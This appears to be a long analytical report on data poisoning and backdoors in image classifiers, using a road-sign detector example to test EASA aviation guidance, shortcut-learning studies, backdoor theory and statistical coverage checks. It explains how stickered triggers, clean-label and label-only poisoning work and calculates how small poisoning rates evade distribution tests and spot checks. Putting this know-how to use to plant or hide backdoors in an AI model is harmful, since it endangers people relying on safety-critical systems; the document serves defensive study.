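The list opens with the word "include", so applicants may add to it. Even without additions, it can help catch some poison. It gives annotation special attention, and a reviewer who finds a stop sign labelled "speed limit" will correct it whether or not the error was deliberate. In the first row, however, the reviewer looks for residual errors and missing values, and version C has neither.

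Applicants should be able to trace every dataset back to its source data and reproduce each operation on it. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. But as with Hawkins's random split, poisoned images from one delivery can end up in both the training and test sets.

Two checks on the trained model are also relevant, but both could miss a backdoor. Applicants should analyse the model's errors on the training data to find systematic ones. This analysis would count no errors on the poisoned images in version B, and neither would a test on a set containing such images. Applicants should also show that the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes to the training data do not change the model much. EASA's examples of such changes are replaced data points, noise and labelling errors. Random replacements resemble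 the scattered errors of version A more than an attack. The steady average accuracy of the BadNets networks also suggests that a backdoor would hardly show if the applicant compared the models only on ordinary images.

### The controls nearest to a poisoning check

Removing inliers sounds the most promising, because an inlier is bad data hidden among good data. EASA's example is a value recorded in the wrong unit. If someone enters 30 degrees Fahrenheit as 30 degrees Celsius, a day just below freezing is recorded as a hot one, and both temperatures may be within the domain. An engineer could find the mistake by comparing the entry with the date and place. The same comparison could catch an attacker who gave an image false details about when or where it was taken.

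It would not catch version C, because nothing in that version lies "incorrectly" within the domain. Version B has false labels, but the label check deals with those. EASA says that inliers are difficult to distinguish from good values, even though nobody has deliberately hidden the accidental ones.

Traceability is more useful against insiders. If an employee swaps some images after cleaning, a colleague can repeat the recorded steps on the source data and see that the result doesn't match. Human labelling is harder to repeat, but a record of who entered each label could show that the 100 wrong labels in version B came from one account. Traceability doesn't stop a supplier whose original photographs already contain the sticker, because the record will correctly lead back to those photographs. It would later help investigators find everything else that supplier had delivered.

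EASA doesn't specify how to protect stored data against corruption, and the strength of the protection depends on the mechanism. A plain checksum is a number computed from a file, and if the file is damaged, the number no longer matches. An attacker who can replace both the file and the stored number can compute a new one that matches. A cryptographic signature made with a secret key prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. Either mechanism would satisfy a reviewer worried about faulty disks, but only the signature is much use against a capable intruder. Neither helps if the data was already poisoned when it was stored.

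### Where poisoning appears

Another note under DA-04 refers readers concerned about intentional corruption, or "data set poisoning", to section C.6.1 on organisations for "specific objectives". The relevant provision there, ORG-02, says that an organisation should continuously assess information-security risks in design, production and operation. It lists unauthorised alterations of the training, validation and test sets among the scenarios an organisation "could consider", but gives no method for finding poisoned samples.

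EASA's main security objectives are in yet another part of the document, with the safety and ethics assessments:

- **IS-01:** identify the information-security risks that affect safety, for each system "and its data sets".
- **IS-02:** document how to mitigate these risks.
- **IS-03:** validate and verify that the security controls are effective.

The suggestions under IS-01 list poisoning, evasion (manipulating the inputs of a finished model) and "oracle" attacks (sending a model many inputs to learn how it works).

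Differences in the guidance's wording matter for version C. ORG-02 refers to "unauthorised alterations", but a supplier who delivers stickered signs under contract has made an authorised addition. IS-01 more broadly describes an attacker who alters data to steer the algorithm in a chosen direction. A cautious applicant would apply this broader wording to added data too. The glossary mentions backdoors, but its worked example is label flipping, with helicopters relabelled en masse as aircraft. The example is slightly odd because helicopters are aircraft. Readers who took it as typical would expect a good label review to be enough to catch poisoned data.

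Security requirements have a firmer legal basis than the data objectives. Two EU information security regulations apply to approved aviation organisations, one from October 2025 and the other from 2026, and EASA cites data poisoning during development as an example of a risk that companies will have to manage under them. The agency also says that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that protection may degrade faster than for standard aviation technology. Systems should therefore fail safely if an unforeseen attack succeeds.

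### One set of evidence for two purposes

For concrete controls, EASA refers applicants to *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Under IS-02, EASA says that some of ENISA's controls specific to machine learning "appear to be in line with some of the learning assurance objectives", but it does not specify which controls or objectives.

An applicant could reasonably read this as permission to use the same evidence twice, which would be sensible for some controls. For example, a signed, reproducible data pipeline protects against both mix-ups and intruders, and having two teams build separate pipelines would waste money and probably introduce new mistakes.

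For other controls it would be misleading. Suppose an applicant tests its label review by planting 100 random wrong labels, and the reviewers find 95. This is good evidence for the accuracy requirement under DM-07, and also for a claim about version B if the reviewers check those images as carefully. For version C, the expected number of detections is zero. Reporting only "95% of defects found" in the security file would hide this difference.

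IS-03 guards against the mistake if applicants follow it closely. Under IS-03, verification of a control should take into account the specific threat being considered, so a figure measured on random errors shouldn't be enough for clean-label poisoning. The applicant could plant known clean-label poisons in a copy of the dataset and measure how many the control finds. EASA's example is STRIP, which overlays other images on an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. STRIP was built to detect backdoors in a trained model, and none of the five qualities under DM-07 includes a similar test. But EASA offers it only as an example of what applicants "could" apply.

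The guidance also lets an applicant compensate for incomplete learning assurance with what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup system. Applicants may not use this mitigation to make up for gaps in information security. A data check might therefore be acceptable as partial evidence of quality if a backup system is in place, but still be inadequate as a defence against poisoning.

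It is less clear how strictly authorities will enforce this. Where EASA grades security work by assurance level, as in product certification, applicants may be able to negotiate some of the security objectives with the authority.

### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

EASA has since begun turning this guidance into rules. *NPA 2025-07*, a notice of proposed amendment from 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act. That section contains Articles 10 and 15, and its requirements apply to aviation through the sector's own rules, as they do for road vehicles. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the individual fields of aviation.

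Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the regulatory team of the training company CAE, which describes the proposed requirements as high-level and technology-independent. Such requirements are unlikely to prescribe a test for poisoned images. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking list one of the information-security regulations among the related rules, so the agency at least has an opportunity to connect the requirements with information security.

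Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

The agency's summaries of the two drafts do not mention poisoning or announce any change in how Issue 02 divides the work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the new issue, still describes learning assurance as resting on correct, complete and representative data, and the security assessment as part of a separate block that applicants must always complete. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the structure has not changed, though the wording of some objectives may have.

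A paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 mixes data quality and security slightly more. Among its questions about AI assurance, EASA (2026) suggests asking how datasets were selected, labelled and "protected". It mentions cyber threats under monitoring after deployment, when any poisoned data would already have affected the model. An authority could interpret "protected" to include protection against poisoning and ask about it much earlier, together with the questions about labels.

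The new issue may also make the origin of data harder to establish. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the new issue cautiously allows off-the-shelf models, such as large language models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. A company that builds on such a model did not collect the original training data and often cannot inspect it, so it will probably be unable to trace that data as DA-04 requires.

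## Theory on whether a backdoor differs from an ordinary pattern in the data

The standards and guidance above mostly cover accidental defects and deliberate poisoning separately. Training does not distinguish between them, because it uses any pattern that helps predict the labels. It is therefore unclear whether a data check could tell a planted pattern from an accidental one, and several researchers have studied this question theoretically.

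### Shortcut learning

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not once the model is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position instead of shape. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the researchers put the objects elsewhere.

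The moons were also smaller, so a rule based on position, shape or the number of white pixels would have fitted the dataset equally well. Geirhos and colleagues point out that tests on similar data cannot show which rule a network has learned, and that the training data do not indicate which one its developers intended. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because if cows nearly always stand on grass, most new photographs of cows will show them on grass too.

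### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented an accidental case in detail using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 for guessing).

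A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2%) than in the NIH data (1.2%), so the source of an X-ray was a good predictor of the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A second network, trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the picture, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions in each picture were individually enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

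To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
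| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network performed better on data from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on data from Indiana. Only the network trained on the balanced set performed about equally well on both.

A label check would not have solved this, because the tokens really were on the patients and correct labels would not have removed the shortcut as long as the pneumonia rates differed. In this respect the X-rays resemble version C of the running example, the speed-limit signs with a sticker and a true label. Visual inspection was not reliable either. Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with inverted colours, which the network could easily use, but Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they went through images by hand.

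The problem has persisted since 2018. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blanked out a box around the lungs in a Spanish dataset and trained a network on what remained. The network still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74.

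### The argument that a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They added computer-generated hats to some of the cat images in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier became more likely to predict "cat" when a picture contained a hat. Some genuine photos also show cats in hats, so it is unclear why a detector should flag the edited images and not the genuine ones.

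Ordinary features can also work as triggers when the training data hasn't been poisoned. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

Statisticians have long had methods for finding bad samples that an adversary has mixed in with good ones. These methods assume that the good samples follow a distribution with known properties, so a sample far outside it is suspect. Khaddaj and colleagues note that nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so backdoor detectors rely on other assumptions, such as that poisoned images form a separate group inside the network or that the trigger is small. An adaptive attack can break the first assumption, and the hats break the second.

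This argument rests on examples rather than a theorem, but it still means that anyone who claims a check finds backdoors has to say which assumption the check depends on.

### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own. They define a feature as a function that returns 1 if an image contains some pattern and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's support is the set of training images that contain the pattern, so in version B, where stickered stop signs are labelled "speed limit", the sticker's support is the 100 poisoned images. The feature's strength is the benefit of one more supporting image:

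s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average score of models trained with exactly k supporting images, measured on other images that have the feature. The score is the model's output for the assigned label minus its highest output for any other label.

Their first assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with equally large support. They reason that a model trained without poisoned images should do badly on them, while a successful attack makes it do well, so the score has to rise steeply at some point as poisoned images are added to the training set. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have good reason to find it first.

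Their second assumption is that datamodels are accurate. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts the score on one image from the list of images used in training. To fit it, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record the scores. Each training image then gets a weight for its effect on the image in question. The strength of a feature is approximately the average, over all images z that have it, of

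(mean weight on z of images with the feature) − (mean weight on z of all other images)

Poisoned images should therefore stand out as a group whose members raise each other's scores. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the group with the highest value is exactly the poisoned set if both assumptions hold and the trigger's lead is large compared with the datamodels' error.

Finding that group exactly would take too long, and the defender doesn't know its size, so the algorithm starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as the value improves. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes between 10 and 5,120. Images that often end up in the final groups get a high score, and the defender deletes the 10% with the highest scores. The proof does not cover this approximate search, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

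Khaddaj and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 small networks for each. The dirty-label setups combined two triggers with two poisoning rates. In two of the clean-label setups, the attacker also altered the images using Turner and colleagues' method.

| Setup | Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after deletion |
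|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.8% |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 96.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 99.2% | 2.3% |
| 5 | Clean-label, altered images | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.9% |
| 6 | Clean-label, altered images | 5% | 58.6% | 0.8% |
| 7 | Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| 8 | Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 50.6% | 3.4% |

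All eight attack success rates ended below 4%, although the paper describes only seven as low. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The result for setup 5 means little because that attack hardly worked in the first place.

The method failed at first on Setup 2. This setup had 2,500 poisoned images, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250. That was enough for the networks to learn the backdoor so well that further examples made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this, though the defender also had to delete 20% of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues could see what had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes, and an attacker might add extra poison to cause this failure.

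The algorithm also deletes many clean images. In setup 1 it removes 5,000 images, of which at most 750 are poisoned. On the running example it would remove 10,000 to get rid of 100. The lowest poisoning rate in the experiments was also fifteen times the example's 0.1%. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since a few more pictures of it quickly improve accuracy. For a road-sign detector, the equivalent would be a rare sign, so a filter that deletes strong features could make the dataset less complete.

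Some backdoors do not fit the definition of support. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) changed the labels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2%, but did not alter the images. None of the images contained the trigger, so its support was empty. They chose the labels so that training on them would move a network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on ordinary poisoned data. The attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. A careful label review could catch many of these errors, but 2% is no more than the rate of wrong classes in KITTI, so the error rate alone would not look suspicious.

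### Room for a backdoor in the model

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove when a backdoor is possible in two-class classification. The attacker adds mislabelled samples with a trigger that does not change an input's true class, and the learner picks a rule with the fewest training errors from a fixed family. The result depends on the family's memorization capacity, which is the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which it can assign any labels while staying correct on ordinary data. No backdoor of this kind can succeed if this capacity is zero for triggered inputs, but a successful attack exists if it is one or more.

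A simple classifier shows how a backdoor can leave results on clean images unchanged. Suppose it uses two numbers per image: x₁ is −1 for a stop sign and +1 for a speed-limit sign, and x₂ is 1 if there is a sticker and 0 otherwise. The rule classifies an image as a speed-limit sign when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. If no clean image has a sticker, x₂ is 0 for all of them, so w₂ doesn't affect how they are classified. Training on poisoned images can then lead to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. With these weights, the rule classifies every clean sign correctly, but a stop sign with a sticker scores −1 + 2 = +1 and is classified as a speed-limit sign.

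Manoj and Blum show that for linear rules in d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s when ordinary data occupies only s of those dimensions. An attacker can plant that many different backdoors at once.

If the developers add stop signs with stickers, correctly labelled "stop", no rule of this form fits both these images and the poisoned ones, so some training errors must remain and somebody may investigate. This is a theoretical reason to expect that improving completeness can hinder a backdoor. But it helps only with triggers that the developers think to include. Manoj and Blum also give another family of rules whose capacity is above zero even when the data covers every possible input. A large neural network may also memorise the contradictory images one by one.

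Another result is that the number of poisoned samples that is enough for an attack depends on how complex the family of rules is and how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be, but not on the amount of clean data. The poisoned share can therefore become vanishingly small as the dataset grows. If 100 stickered images are enough in a set of 100,000, the theorem gives no reason to expect that collecting a million would prevent the attack.

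Manoj and Blum also prove that a defender who knows the full set of possible triggers and has enough data can use a procedure that either produces a classifier resistant to all of them or rejects the dataset as corrupted. They show that filtering out enough poison and learning a resistant classifier are nearly equivalent problems. As long as the poisoned share stays below a fixed limit, a solution to one yields a solution to the other. But knowing the possible triggers is a strong assumption. The results also concern dirty-label poison, so they don't apply directly to version C, and Manoj and Blum leave open how well the procedure detects backdoors in deep learning.

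### Backdoors that nobody planted

Researchers use "natural backdoor" in two senses. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean a weakness in a model trained on clean data. The researchers searched 56 models from the internet for fixed changes to the input that would not mislead a person but would make the model give a chosen wrong answer. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign 93.8% of the validation images to the target class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the word "tomatoes" reversed the result for 90% of the test reviews.

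Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the datasets. They deliberately define a backdoor without regard to its origin, just as a flaw in software counts as a vulnerability whether or not a programmer put it there on purpose. But an attacker looking for a natural backdoor needs the finished model to search, while a poisoner can choose the trigger before the model exists.

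Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) use "natural backdoor" in a different sense in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. They searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear with many others, such as jeans with motorcycles, guitars and umbrellas. They then relabelled the photographs containing jeans so that jeans became the trigger. In the main experiments, these relabelled images made up 20% of the training data.

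Across three triggers from Open Images, the models on average classified 72% of clean images correctly and assigned 68% of triggered images to the attacker's class. Without the relabelling, the figures were 79% and 0%, so the co-occurring objects worked as triggers only after someone changed the labels. Wenger and colleagues show that an attacker can build a physical backdoor from ordinary, unedited photographs, but they do not show that public datasets already contain working backdoors. The photographs would pass any check for digital tampering, though a reviewer who saw a motorcycle labelled as a guitar would presumably correct the label.

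### Whether backdoors and shortcuts are the same thing

One argument for treating backdoors and ordinary patterns as the same phenomenon is that models learn both because they help predict the assigned labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalizes this by defining a trigger as an added feature whose correlation with the label comes from distorted sampling and does not exist in the real world. Zech and colleagues distorted their sampling this way when they varied the pneumonia rates between hospitals. Without changing any images or labels, they controlled how strongly the network relied on which hospital an image came from. A dishonest employee who selects the training data could do the same.

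False alarms from scanners are further evidence that backdoors can arise without poisoning. Tao and colleagues ran existing scanners for planted backdoors on their 56 normally trained models and found up to 65 backdoors. None came from poisoning, but the scanners were right to flag the models. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) likewise links natural backdoors in models of program code to shortcut learning from clean but biased data.

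The case against rests on what an attacker can choose:

- **Strength.** An attacker can make the trigger outweigh everything else in the image. This difference is the least convincing, because the patch and the word "tomatoes" were very strong without any help from a poisoner.
- **Rarity.** The hospital's traces were in nearly every X-ray, so a test at a third hospital exposed the problem. An attacker can put a sticker on 0.1% of the images and pick a design that ordinary test images are unlikely to contain.
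- **Timing.** A shortcut fails whenever conditions change, and those failures show up in field tests and accident statistics. A backdoor can stay inactive through all the testing and fail at a junction and on a day that the attacker selects.

So the claim is well supported as an account of how models learn, but it is a poor guide to testing.

### What a check of the data can establish

If a model learns a backdoor the same way it learns an ordinary pattern, tools for finding bias should find some backdoors. *RoentMod* groups the methods for finding shortcuts in medical images into heatmaps of the regions that most affect a prediction, tests for particular shortcuts, and edited images that differ in one respect. For version C, an engineer would have to suspect stickers before using the tests or edited images, which is the same limit that error guessing has under ISO/PAS 8800.

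*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that only a few studies have treated backdoor poisoning as a spurious correlation. It suggests adapting methods that look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. For road-sign images, each supplier could be treated as an environment, as each hospital is for X-rays. If only one supplier's images link stickers to speed-limit labels, comparing suppliers might reveal the link, provided the developer has recorded who supplied each image.

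Recent theory has not settled how hard poisoned data can be to detect. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates Manoj and Blum's conditions for when an attack exists. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no existing poisoning attack has been proved to evade every efficient detector, and poisoning can leave separable traces inside the trained network. The proofs of undetectability concern attackers with more control than someone who only poisons data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that even someone who can read all of the model's parameters cannot detect.

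*RPP* (2026) presents a detector with a certificate for finding poisoned training samples, and reports that no earlier method had one. If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, any such certificate must depend on an assumption about the triggers or the data, and a safety case that cites the certificate would need evidence that the assumption holds.

No check of the data alone can establish intent. Suppose a road authority puts yellow inspection stickers on some of its speed-limit signs, and a survey car happens to photograph 100 of them. An attacker could assemble the same 100 photographs with the same correct labels. Any check that uses only the images and labels must produce the same result in both cases.

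Some poisons are easier to recognise. If 100 photographs contain the same sticker, identical to the pixel and always in the same corner, accident is an unlikely explanation. That judgement relies on knowledge of how real stickers and cameras behave, which is the kind of assumption about the data that Khaddaj and colleagues describe. Whether or not someone planted the pattern, the developers should remove it or add images that break its link with the label, because it may cause the model to misread stop signs. To decide whether the supplier is dishonest, they would need delivery records, access logs or a conversation with the road authority.

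## Calculations on coverage, representativeness and spot checks

A check that cannot distinguish a deliberate pattern from an accidental one may still detect that the data have changed. Arithmetic mostly determines how large the change must be, and by that standard 100 images in 100,000 are very few.

### Counting images in cells

Hawkins's six conditions for the road-sign detector give 1,728 cells, one for each combination of levels, and engineers check completeness by counting the images in each cell. Combinatorial coverage is less demanding and requires only that the data include every combination of levels for any t conditions. With t = 2, there are only 183 pairs of levels to find. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used it to select training sets of handwritten digits that led to robust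 performance, so this coverage is useful in itself.

With 100,000 images, an average cell holds 58. If an attacker adds the 100 stickered speed-limit signs of version C in the same mix of conditions as the other images, the average cell gains 0.06 of an image. If the attacker edits stickers into existing images instead, the counts for weather and light do not change. A careless attacker who took all 100 photographs in the same conditions would raise one cell from about 58 to 158, but some cells will already be much fuller than that, since cameras record many more dry days than foggy ones. An annotator might record the sticker as obscuration, but it would count the same as a leaf or a splash of mud.

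Engineers could count stickers separately if they thought of it. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) chose parameters for a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used six for the aircraft's position and attitude, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, and noted that a full list of operating conditions could be infinite. They also defined "tertiary concepts", such as nearby mountains or the colour of the fields, which should not affect detection. A sticker on a sign is a tertiary concept in this sense, and engineers have little reason to plan coverage for things that should not affect detection. Cappi and colleagues propose examining which concepts a trained model relied on and treating any reliance on tertiary ones as a bias to remove. This could reveal a backdoor, but only if one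 of the examined images contained the trigger.

### Testing the distribution

A dataset can fill every cell and still contain far too many images of one kind, so engineers also compare the distribution of each parameter with a target. The chi-squared test divides the parameter's range into bins and calculates

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ)

where n is the number of images, Oᵢ the number in bin i and pᵢ the share that the target assigns to that bin. A result above a critical value counts as a mismatch.

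The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. It uses the cumulative distribution F(z), the share of images whose value is at most z, and takes the largest gap between the dataset and the target:

D = max |F_data(z) − F_target(z)|

At the usual 5% level, the critical value is about 1.36/√n, or 0.0043 for 100,000 images. Each image contributes 1/n to the cumulative distribution, so 100 poisoned images cannot shift it by more than 0.001 at any point. This limit holds for every parameter, whatever images the attacker chooses.

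The attacker would have to poison about 430 images before the shift alone could reach the critical value. At a constant poisoning rate of 0.1%, the developer would need (1.36/0.001)² images, or about 1.85 million, for the shift just to equal the critical value, even if all the poisoned images were at one extreme of the parameter. If the developer compared the data with a second sample of the same size instead of an exact target, each sample would need about 3.7 million images.

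Detection is more feasible at higher poisoning rates. The faint wave pattern that Barni and colleagues added to 1.25% of their 16,000 traffic signs could in principle shift a distribution by 0.0125, slightly above the critical value of 0.011 for a set of that size. But the pattern would have to greatly change something that the developers measure, such as brightness.

### More data and better statistics

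Collecting 1.85 million images would create another problem, because in very large datasets even negligible deviations become statistically significant. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried the chi-squared test on 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters. One parameter, the time to closest approach, was almost uniform because of the way the simulations ran. The test still rejected uniformity, whatever number of bins they used. A dataset large enough for such a test to detect 0.1% of poison is therefore also large enough for it to flag harmless deviations.

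Stefani and colleagues switched to two measures of how large a deviation is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is the target share of a bin and Q the observed share. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n). They rate a KL divergence below 0.05 or a V below 0.10 as "excellent". The table shows the largest effect that 100 poisoned images in a dataset of 100,000 can have on each measure if the other images match the target perfectly.

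| Measure | Largest effect of 100 poisoned images | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.001 | 0.0043 |
| Chi-squared, 100 equal bins | 9.9 | 123 |
| KL divergence | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Cramér's V, 100 equal bins | 0.01 | 0.10 |

By the KL measure, such a dataset could keep its "excellent" rating even if an attacker supplied almost 5% of it. Developers could set a stricter threshold, and EASA advises applicants to set their requirements before choosing a technique, so that they don't justify a result after the fact. But a threshold strict enough to catch 0.1% would bring back the false alarms.

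These measures work well for their intended purpose. In the collision data, nearly 90% of the bins for relative altitude contained samples, but the data clearly failed on KL divergence, with a value of 1.04. The samples clustered around zero, while the target distribution was much wider.

Version B, in which stop signs are labelled "speed limit", is the easiest for a distribution test to catch because it changes the class counts. If the attacker relabels 100 of 1,000 stop signs and the dataset has 5,000 speed-limit signs, a chi-squared test with three categories (stop, speed limit and everything else) gives 100²/1,000 + 100²/5,000 = 12, which is above the critical value of 6. With 43 categories, one for each class, the same 12 would be far below the critical value of 58. Both tests require the developer to know the true share of stop signs very precisely. Chen and colleagues considered counting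 labels as a defence but rejected it because their clean face data were already highly uneven.

Some tests compare many features at once. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) reduced each image to a short list of numbers and tested whether those numbers had shifted. The smallest share of altered images they tried was 10%, a hundred times the rate in the running example. They explicitly do not offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks, because it is trivial to construct a shift that those numbers don't reflect.

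Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, studied much smaller changes, using a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They tested the joint distribution of the features and a synthetic label. When they flipped 0.29% to 0.57% of the labels, neither of their two most scalable tests detected the change reliably. Under stronger changes, the best test detected 80.4% of the affected portions of the data, with 3.2% false alarms. They simulated gradual changes in a business, not an attack, but even their weak changes were three to six times as large as 0.1%.

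### Inspecting a random sample

People can also simply look at some of the images. If a share p of the dataset is poisoned and an inspector draws n images at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned image is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Images inspected | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

In the running example, checking 3,000 images would be manageable and would have a good chance of success. The last column corresponds to the 57 poisoned images that Chen and colleagues hid among about 600,000. They also used five poisoned images to plant a narrower backdoor, which responds to one particular photograph. An inspector who drew 1,000 images from that dataset would have a 0.8% chance of drawing one of the five.

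The inspector must also recognise a poisoned image when it appears in the sample. If the probability of that is r, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ. In version B, r should be high. With r = 0.95 and 1,000 images inspected, the chance of finding at least one poisoned image is 61%.

Finding a poisoned image is useful only if someone asks why the sticker is there and searches the rest of the data for more. In a dataset with KITTI's 2.6% of wrong classes, the same 1,000 images would contain about 26 accidental errors and one poisoned image. An inspector who corrects them all and moves on leaves 99 of the 100 poisoned images in place.

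In version C, r is zero if the inspector only checks labels. An inspector with a broader task might notice the sticker, but a single sticker on a road sign is not unusual. The inspector would probably need to see at least two stickered images to become suspicious, and the chance of drawing two or more in 1,000 images is 26%. Inspecting one class at a time works better. The stickered images make up 2% of the 5,000 speed-limit signs, so a sample of 150 from that class would contain three on average, and the inspector would see them close together.

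This helps only with triggers that people can see. Chen and colleagues blended the sunglasses into the training faces at 20% opacity, which they thought made the glasses hard to notice.

### Rare images are welcome

An attacker can get rare images into a dataset more easily when developers are looking for such images. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) presents algorithms that find combinations with too few samples and identify which data to add. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a measure of the combinations present in unlabelled data but missing from the labelled set. Both methods are sensible ways to improve a dataset, and both give priority to unusual samples.

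If the 100 images of version C each filled a different empty cell, they would raise the coverage of Hawkins's 1,728 cells by 5.8 percentage points. If a developer later became suspicious of these images and deleted them, those 100 cells would be empty again, leaving gaps in the evidence that the dataset is complete.

### Adding known triggers as dimensions

Developers can respond by adding known types of trigger to the list of parameters, and the method works very well for those triggers. Suppose annotators record whether each sign has a sticker. Speed-limit signs make up 5% of the images, so if stickers had nothing to do with the class, about 5 of the 100 stickered signs in version C would be speed-limit signs, but all 100 are. The chi-squared statistic for this difference is about 1,900, against a critical value of 3.8. Even if another 1,000 signs, spread evenly over all classes, had genuine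 stickers, the statistic would still be about 170. The choice of parameters therefore matters far more than the size of the dataset or the sensitivity of the test.

With the new dimension, completeness also requires correctly labelled images of stop signs with stickers. Manoj and Blum's theory gives some reason to expect that such images would hinder the backdoor.

The effort required depends on whether the developers try to cover every combination of feature values or only every pair. Ten extra yes-or-no features would multiply the 1,728 cells by 1,024, to nearly 1.8 million, and most would stay empty. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* acknowledges that covering every combination may not be feasible. The number of pairs of feature values would rise only from 183 to 783, although someone would still have to annotate every image for all ten features.

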